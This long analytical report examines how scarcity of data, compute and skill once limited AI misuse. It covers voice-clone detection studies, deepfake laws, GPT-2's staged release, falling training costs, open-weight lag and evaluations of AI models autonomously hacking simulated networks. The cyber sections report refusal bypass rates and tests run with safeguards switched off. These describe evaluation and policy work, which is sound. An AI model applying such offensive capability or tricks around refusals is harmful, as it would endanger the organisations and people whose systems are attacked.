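Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones of 220 Americans' voices. They made each clone from two short recordings, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same kind of service to clone 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each, and removed obvious flaws from both the clones and the real recordings. Müller and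 Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a public online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 old and new speech systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 people whether pairs of clips had the same speaker.

| Test | Question | Yes, for clones or fakes | Yes, for real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person? | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
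| Tang and Groh | Same person? | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Human? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Human? | 58% (70% in a repeat) | 62% (72% in a repeat) |
| Müller and Choong | Human? | 29% | 64% |

The column for real recordings is as important as the one for clones. Tang and Groh's listeners rejected 41% of clones as a different person, but they also rejected 31% of genuine pairs, so the first figure alone overstates the protection. Their genuine pairs came from different interviews, and people's voices vary between occasions. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves through the same web application, which probably made genuine pairs easier to match. In both tests, listeners accepted clones only somewhat less often than a second real recording of the same person.

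Müller and Choong's lower figure of 29% averages over many older systems whose fakes people can still catch. Listeners accepted 39% of fakes from commercial systems as real, the same share as in Barrington and colleagues' test. The game also showed people the harder fakes more often. Players became more suspicious of real speech over time. They accepted 73% of genuine recordings in a 2021 version of the game but 64% five years later, while catching fakes about as often as before.

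These experiments mostly make the listener's task easier than a fraudulent phone call would. In the tests of whether a voice is human, people know that some of the clips are fake, and nobody is pressing them for money. However, most of the listeners did not know the speakers, and one might expect a mother to know her son's voice. There is little evidence on familiar voices, and it is not reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, found that people usually detect clones 60–80% of the time, but it cites one experiment in which they detected the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

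Training may help a little. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each clip, improved from 67% to 71% over about the first 20 rounds, though some of the gain may reflect which players kept playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their answers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably detect these voices unaided.

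### What the fraud figures show

Reports of voice-cloning fraud predate the three-second systems. Helmus recounts a 2019 case in which the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supplier's account because a caller sounded like the boss of the parent company. The following year, a man in Philadelphia reported wiring $9,000 after a caller he took to be his son said he was in jail and needed a lawyer. The son was not a public figure. Neither account proves that the caller used software, since a good mimic or a bad phone line could also explain the mistake.

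Official statistics took longer to appear. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to have a section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the section's totals as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, a little over 4% of all losses reported to the bureau that year. Older adults lost $352 million of this, according to AARP, the American association for people over 50.

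These totals cover all AI-assisted fraud, not only voice cloning. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, which often use fake profiles and videos of famous people. The remaining $261 million or so includes calls from a supposed relative in distress, along with every other kind of AI-assisted fraud. Some investment scams may use cloned voices too. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report the use of AI only if they suspect it, and fewer will suspect it as clones improve. Some victims may also blame AI for an ordinary impersonation. There is only one year of data, so this series can't show whether losses rose as cloning came to need shorter voice samples.

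### Who lost protection

A falling data requirement changes little for a film star. In an invented example, a convincing fake takes 400 pictures, and a stranger can find 10,000 usable pictures of the star but only 40 of a schoolteacher. The margin, or the requirement divided by the number of pictures the forger can obtain, is 0.04 for the star and 10 for the teacher. If the requirement drops to 20, the teacher's margin falls to 0.5, and the teacher loses a protection the star never had. Famous people became more exposed after 2018 mainly because the tools became cheaper and easier to use and people shared finished models.

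The teacher's protection always depended on who the attacker was. A former partner with a phone full of holiday pictures, or a school friend with a few minutes of video, could have met the 2018 requirement for faces. Commentators who observed that ordinary people had too few images online were thinking of attackers who were strangers, but a person who wants to humiliate a private individual often knows the victim. For attackers who knew the victim, the skill and effort required were probably stronger barriers than the lack of images, and apps later removed those barriers too.

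Strangers gained most from the change. In 2018 a stranger looking to target a private person would have needed to find someone unusually well documented. Once one photograph is enough, a stranger can target almost anyone with a profile picture and work through a list of names. The change was similar for voice recordings. Few people outside broadcasting and politics had 20 minutes of clear speech online in 2016, but many have since posted a video of themselves talking for ten seconds.

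People cannot easily regain this protection by being more careful. Someone who deleted most of their pictures might have become a much harder target when a forger needed hundreds. Now that one picture is enough for a crude fake, deleting 39 out of 40 does very little to prevent one, and friends, employers and schools may have published others. A small online presence may still limit a fake's quality, because more material improves it, but the tests of voice clones suggest that even a few seconds of audio can produce a clone that many listeners accept.

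### Laws against images and against tools

The people who depended most on this shortage had the weakest legal position when it ended. In 2018 Cole told NPR that a celebrity could sue over the misuse of their image, but that the average person had little recourse because "revenge porn" laws were not worded to cover face swaps.

Legislators first targeted the sharing of intimate deepfakes. Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited people from sharing them without consent, and critics objected that it didn't prohibit making them. The government later announced that it would make creation an offence too. In the United States, several states passed laws, and in May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws can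 deter people and limit the damage, but a victim usually has to discover the image first.

The European Union has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. The ban, which extends to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

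The ban is meant to make the tool scarce, because photographs cannot be made scarce again. That seems sensible if most offenders would use an easily available app but would not otherwise learn how to make such pictures. Authorities can find and fine a company that sells a service, but they have much less power over someone who already has an open-weight model on a home computer. The 14.9 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted took place before the ban. It is too early to know how many people the ban will stop.

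Much will depend on how well model-sharing sites enforce their rules, and their record is mixed. One of the two sites in *Deepfakes on Demand* banned content that depicted people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake variants there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. The other site, which hosted far more deepfake variants, banned photorealistic depictions of minors. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and the researchers found no model there designed to depict minors realistically.

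## Compute: withheld models and falling costs

A developer can keep a trained model scarce by not publishing it, because most people can't afford the computing needed to train their own. OpenAI relied on this in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published the full model nine months later.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

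OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights (its trained parameters), the training code and the dataset. It feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, spam and impersonations.

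OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It argued that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so, and would give others time to discuss the implications. The argument therefore required reproduction to stay difficult only for months. OpenAI also wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again after six months.

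The next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) of the research group fast.ai estimated what it would cost to rebuild GPT-2. Its predecessor had taken eight processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed a rebuild would take 80 processors a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before another organisation succeeded.

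In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. It released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. In August it released one with 774 million and planned to publish the full model a few months later.

That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, became the first to publish a comparable model. It had 1.5 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets. They had adapted the code of another language model, Grover, and assembled a similar collection of web pages from OpenAI's description. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000, which matches Howard's estimate. But Google provided the computing through a research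 programme, of the kind Howard had mentioned in February, so even an accurate estimate of the price could be a poor guide to who could train such a model.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Larger language models had come out since August, but OpenAI wanted to complete its plan as a test case for other developers, and to help researchers detect text written by GPT-2. When its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public, so OpenAI thought that releasing the full version would add little risk. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. But it also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and that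 its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text, was not accurate enough to use alone.

### What the delay bought

The students' model appeared six months after the announcement, about three times the minimum Howard had given. In that time, OpenAI's partners measured some threats that had been speculative, and other researchers started work on detection. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on broader grounds, arguing that AI research would be unsustainable unless researchers considered how people would misuse the models they released.

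Others thought the delay had achieved little. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Cohen argued that the delay slowed research on countermeasures more than replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. The cost barrier also did little to stop the most likely abuser, which Howard thought was a foreign power seeking to swing an election. Such a power could easily spend $100,000, but the small organisations that might help with defence could not.

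Researchers used the time the delay gave them, but it is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse even after the students had published their model. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Although the case shows how quickly a shortage of compute can end, it is poor evidence of how much protection the shortage gave.

Developers still follow this precedent, but with shorter delays. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release immediately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

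### From $43,000 to $73

In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the cost of training GPT-2 then and now, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces. By his account, OpenAI used 32 Google chips for a week at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. His own program, nanochat, beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after three hours of training on a rented machine with eight processors. This cost about $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years.

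Three and a half months earlier, the same job had cost about four times as much. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that the program needed about 12 hours to pass GPT-2, or $290 at the same hourly price. Both figures are for the same kind of machine, so the difference must have come from the software and training methods. But many of the improvements came from another public project, so Karpathy was partly catching up with known techniques, and the drop is no reason to expect the cost to keep falling fourfold every few months.

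The $73 covers one successful run by someone who already knows what to do. It leaves out failed experiments, data preparation and the researcher's time. A propagandist would have little use for such a model anyway, since far better ones are free to download.

### Why the same result costs less

Some of the decline comes from hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, training would become about 11 times cheaper in seven years. Something else would have to explain the remaining factor of roughly 50 in Karpathy's comparison. This split is rough because newer chips also do lower-precision arithmetic much faster, which can add a further factor of up to ten.

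Better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations, and combined with cheaper chips they can make training costs fall very steeply. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Outsiders do not always share in these gains. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's, so rivals have to rediscover such methods or wait for a leak.

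A smaller model that scores as well as a larger one costs less to run, and running costs are what most users pay for. To make this saving possible, a developer may spend more on training, which is a one-time expense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that recent models learned from about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 formula recommends.

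Laptops show this effect even without better hardware. ailocal's *The Hardware Stood Still* reports that the most memory anyone could buy in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026, while the score of the best downloadable model that would fit rose from 10 to 47 on a widely used index. The score of 47 somewhat overstates what the laptop can do. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, it belongs to the full-precision version of a 284-billion-parameter model, which fits only after heavy compression. But a 27-billion-parameter model released the same week scored 46 and takes up just 15 gigabytes when compressed.

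When someone publishes a model's weights, as the students did for GPT-2 in August 2019, nobody else has to pay to train it. The other causes only lower the training cost, which somebody still has to pay before a new group gets its own model.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs do not help only latecomers. Pilz and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy f_h(i) operations at current hardware prices. Current training methods turn those operations into performance p:

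p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips or methods improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford that level. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect.

If a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level, the biggest spender reaches it first. As training costs fall, a medium-sized company and eventually an individual can train a model with that capability, but by then the biggest spender has moved well beyond it. Leaders can also extend their advantage by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

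Bottleneck arguments depend on the time between the leader's discovery and everyone else's access. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use this time to prepare, for example by having their stronger models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They acknowledge that this may not work where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology.

A lead also helps little once extra performance stops making a difference. In the Cornell survey, doubling GPT-2's size hardly made its text more credible, which may reflect such a ceiling. If a harm needs only a fixed level of capability, more people become able to cause it however far ahead the leaders are.

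### How far open-weight models trail

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. But open-weight releases let people use models trained by others, so how long they wait for advanced capabilities depends largely on how soon someone releases an open-weight model as good as the leading closed ones.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the score that an open-weight model has now. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version for computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days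 that open-weight models took to match earlier leading scores. For home computers, Epoch AI considered models that run on a single gaming processor costing less than $2,500.

| Published | Source | Models compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Those that run on one gaming processor | 6–12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
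| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Best open-weight model, hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

The estimates use different tests, so they cannot show whether the lag is growing. AISI's series suggests that the lag in hacking has shrunk from the 6–10 months estimated for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The lag on practical work may also be longer than test scores suggest, because Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

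A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The four-month lag in Epoch's May estimate was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

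AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On these figures, defenders have between three months and a year. The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, it would grow even while training costs kept falling.

### Digital harms on ordinary hardware

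Someone planning a scam or propaganda campaign needs to run a model but not to train one. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper, Puri (2026) estimated how much computing that takes. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year, probably 2024–25, since Puri consulted many of the sources in May 2025.

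Puri then simulated a series of harmful campaigns, including disinformation, sexual extortion and fraud with cloned voices. To set a realistic scale, Puri broke documented cases into the text, images and audio an offender would have to generate, and measured the processing each item took. Puri calculated each campaign's total many times, varying assumptions such as post length and model size. For every campaign, a single chip that US export rules did not restrict could handle much of the estimated range. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have more than enough capacity for even the upper estimates.

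Puri acknowledges that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model is useful, and that it is "not totally proven" that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out these campaigns. Puri expects that they soon will be able to, if they cannot already, and cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

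A larger gap is that the simulation covers only generating content. An offender also has to keep accounts open, reach people who believe the message and, in a fraud, collect the money. Puri's result is good evidence that the need for computing power no longer protects people from these harms, but it doesn't estimate how many attempts would succeed. That need may never have been much protection against some of these harms. In one of the historical cases, a network of automated accounts posted about Brexit without today's language models.

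### Rules that use training compute as a threshold

Some governments decide whether a model needs extra scrutiny based on how much computation went into it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

In the main defence of such rules, Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that developers may not discover all of them before release. Overseeing a few large developers therefore addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". On this view, the threshold is a way to find the newest and least understood models, and does not need to measure danger precisely. It is also practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

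Epoch's data from May 2026 show how the EU's figure has aged:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Training Kimi K2.5 took little more than half the computation that triggers the rule, yet the model scored far above GPT-4, which exceeded that threshold, and almost as high as GPT-5. The compute figures are estimates, and Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 speculative, but the contrast with GPT-4 is too large for small errors to matter.

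If the threshold was meant to mark a level of capability, it stopped doing so in less than three years. A defender can reply that closed models had reached Kimi K2.5's score months earlier, so regulators had already had a chance to study what such a model can do. That reply is fair about discovering capabilities but weaker on misuse, because the closed models had operators who could step in, while a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 has none. The defence also fails for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

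Lowering the limits would not easily solve the problem. Puri measured the computing needed for ordinary work such as transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and each task took more than any of the simulated harm campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop much legitimate business and research first. Puri estimates that one typical academic experiment uses enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts, images or other items.

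This objection applies most strongly to export controls and other limits on the computing people can use. It applies less to the EU's threshold, which counts the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. A lower threshold could bring smaller models under scrutiny without restricting call centres. But it would not affect the models in Puri's simulations, all of which are below the current threshold and many of which people have already downloaded.

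Limits on computing might still restrict the size of a campaign. Puri accepts this for harms such as mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing directly allows more damage, but notes that the Brexit accounts produced only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

The models covered by any fixed threshold will also change over time. Better training methods let more capable models stay below it, while cheaper chips and larger budgets let more developers exceed it. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep it focused on frontier models, but they would then stop examining new models that are at least as capable as the ones that first worried them.

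## Skill and time in attacks on computer systems

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would change cyberattacks over the next two years. The report is mainly a warning, but it offers some reassurance about advanced attacks. The NCSC was almost certain that attacks would become more numerous and more damaging, and expected AI to help novices a good deal with deceptive emails. It also thought it highly likely that only groups with good training data, significant expertise in both AI and hacking, and ample resources would put AI to more sophisticated uses, and it considered those uses unlikely before 2025.

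### Two forecasts from the NCSC

This bottleneck argument is better specified than most, because the NCSC named the scarce resources, distinguished three groups of attackers by skill and funding, and gave a time period. It expected that finding flaws, writing attack software and moving through a network after breaking in would still rely on human experts in the near term, so any small benefit from AI would go to attackers who were already capable. The agency's own table of ratings fits this only partly. In it, the agency rated novices as getting no help with moving through a network, but a moderate improvement in malicious software and exploits, from a low base, which is more than it expected for organised criminals.

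In its forecast, the NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, such as a system that surpasses people in most intellectual tasks, and told readers to keep that assumption under review. It also saw a realistic possibility that expertise, time and money would matter less as better models spread, which could undermine the forecast.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC said that AI's use in finding and exploiting software flaws was highly likely to be the most significant development. In 2024 it had expected AI to make only a limited difference there. The agency still thought that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term, and that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", so skilled people would have to stay involved. This reassurance was narrower than the one in 2024 and had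 a later date, and the agency added that "technical surprise is likely". Its third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028.

### Why a known flaw was not yet an attack

The NCSC defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a system, and an exploit as code that takes advantage of one. A patch is an update that fixes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet, often because the software's maker does not know about it. Once the maker issues a patch, attackers can use the flaw only against unpatched machines.

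Most flaws are of little use to an attacker on their own. A flaw might make a program crash or mishandle an unusual file. To turn that into control of someone else's machine, an attacker had to understand the program in detail and make it fail reliably in one particular way, despite protections that software makers add to prevent this. Relatively few people could do that, so a list of flaws was much less dangerous than a set of working exploits. An AI model that could find flaws but not exploit them would mostly help defenders, who only need to know what to fix.

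### Claude Mythos Preview

That distinction weakened sharply on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026) quotes Anthropic's technical account, which reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Any expert could have found it in that time, so the shortage of skilled attention had evidently been protecting even software that specialists care about.

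The larger change was in exploit development. According to a summary of Anthropic's account by T3 CIDERS (2026), a university training programme, Mythos Preview went a step beyond the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, because it could build and run working exploits as well as identify flaws. mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that in a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An analyst who had tracked success rates up to Opus 4.6 would have seen rates close to zero and had little warning of the increase.

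Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 181 working exploits may not come from 181 different flaws. The test also covered only one browser, which is a narrow measure of a general skill. But the UK's AISI soon had its own results.

### AISI's tests before the autumn

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. According to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI first questioned models in chat, then gave them "capture-the-flag" puzzles, and then built simulations of multi-step attacks. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

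Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in tests that AISI reported on 30 April 2026. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one puzzle that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

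Puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to plan, link many steps and recover from mistakes. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that typically takes human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

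The NCSC's two-year forecast expired in January 2026, three months before a model first completed The Last Ones. Judged only on its dates, the forecast held up rather well. A security manager still relying on it that spring would have been using an out-of-date argument, and might not have noticed because real-world attacks had not visibly changed.

AISI also measures each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes two estimates of how quickly the horizon grows. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. After a year, the horizon would be 2.8 times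 as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

The February estimate limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The limit makes results comparable across models, but attackers do not have to follow it. In AISI's hardest simulation, described next, the best model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many, and still cost less than $200. The series is therefore better evidence of how fast ability is growing than of how much a paying attacker can do.

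### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security was stronger than that of The Last Ones, an earlier simulation in which AISI had left a way in for models to find. AISI left no such opening in Zero Energy. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that the NCSC helped review its design.

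Two OpenAI models compromised it, without human help, in every run that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz the median times:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

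An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model always succeeds, but if its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5%.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. AISI cautions that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures do not prove that it lacked the ability. Even so, models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though AISI had spent five months building it and had expected it to stay difficult for some time.

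AISI was struck that the Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. This was close to the expertise that, in 2024, the NCSC had expected to remain human.

### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which would normally lead a model to refuse much of this work. The network had automated protections, but no human or AI security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

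Other differences from a real company matter less or have mixed effects. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most and had no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these limits. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, during which an alert team might have noticed it and shut it out. In the chain described earlier, the test provides a lot of evidence about the chance of passing the technical steps but none about the chance of staying hidden.

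The lack of internet access also held the models back, and Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which for now may be the more realistic threat.

Another outside test gives a less complete victory. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

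| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels only imperfectly predict how difficult a challenge is for a model. But neither solved an elite challenge, so GPT-6 Astra evidently still could not do some expert work in September.

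The NCSC's 2025 forecast is harder to defend after December than its first one. The forecast still strictly stands, because it was about attacks that people actually develop and launch, not simulations without defenders. But its supporting reason, that skilled people would need to stay involved, no longer holds for a network like Zero Energy. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk.

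### Who can use the skill

The safeguards that AISI switched off now limit most people's ability to attack computer systems, as a shortage of skill used to. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, if the model can either develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gives both Astra models this rating, and AISI considers its own result to support it. OpenAI can therefore no longer justify releasing these models with an inability argument, and relies instead on refusals, monitoring and checks on who its users are. It reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists.

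OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, eight tries would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The refusal rate was measured on one particular set of requests, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a patient attacker.

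An open-weight model has no operator who can refuse requests. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI was cautious about the biggest recent jumps, so these dates are only a rough guide for planning.

Price is unlikely to keep many people from attempting these attacks. The Decoder reports that AISI paid about $85 to process 100 million tokens in one of its network simulations with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. These are prices for an attempt of a certain length, so a cheaper model may not be cheaper per successful attack if it fails more often. Still, at $1.19 an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

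### The attacker's working hours

Skill and time are easy to confuse because experts supply both. A team that knows how to break into a company can still work on only a few companies at once. Suppose a criminal group has 2,000 working hours a year and needs 20 hours for each target, so it can attack 100. If AI does most of the work and leaves one hour of supervision per target, the group can attack 2,000. Its skill and its chance of success against each target are the same as before, but it should expect 20 times as many successes. (The figures are invented.)

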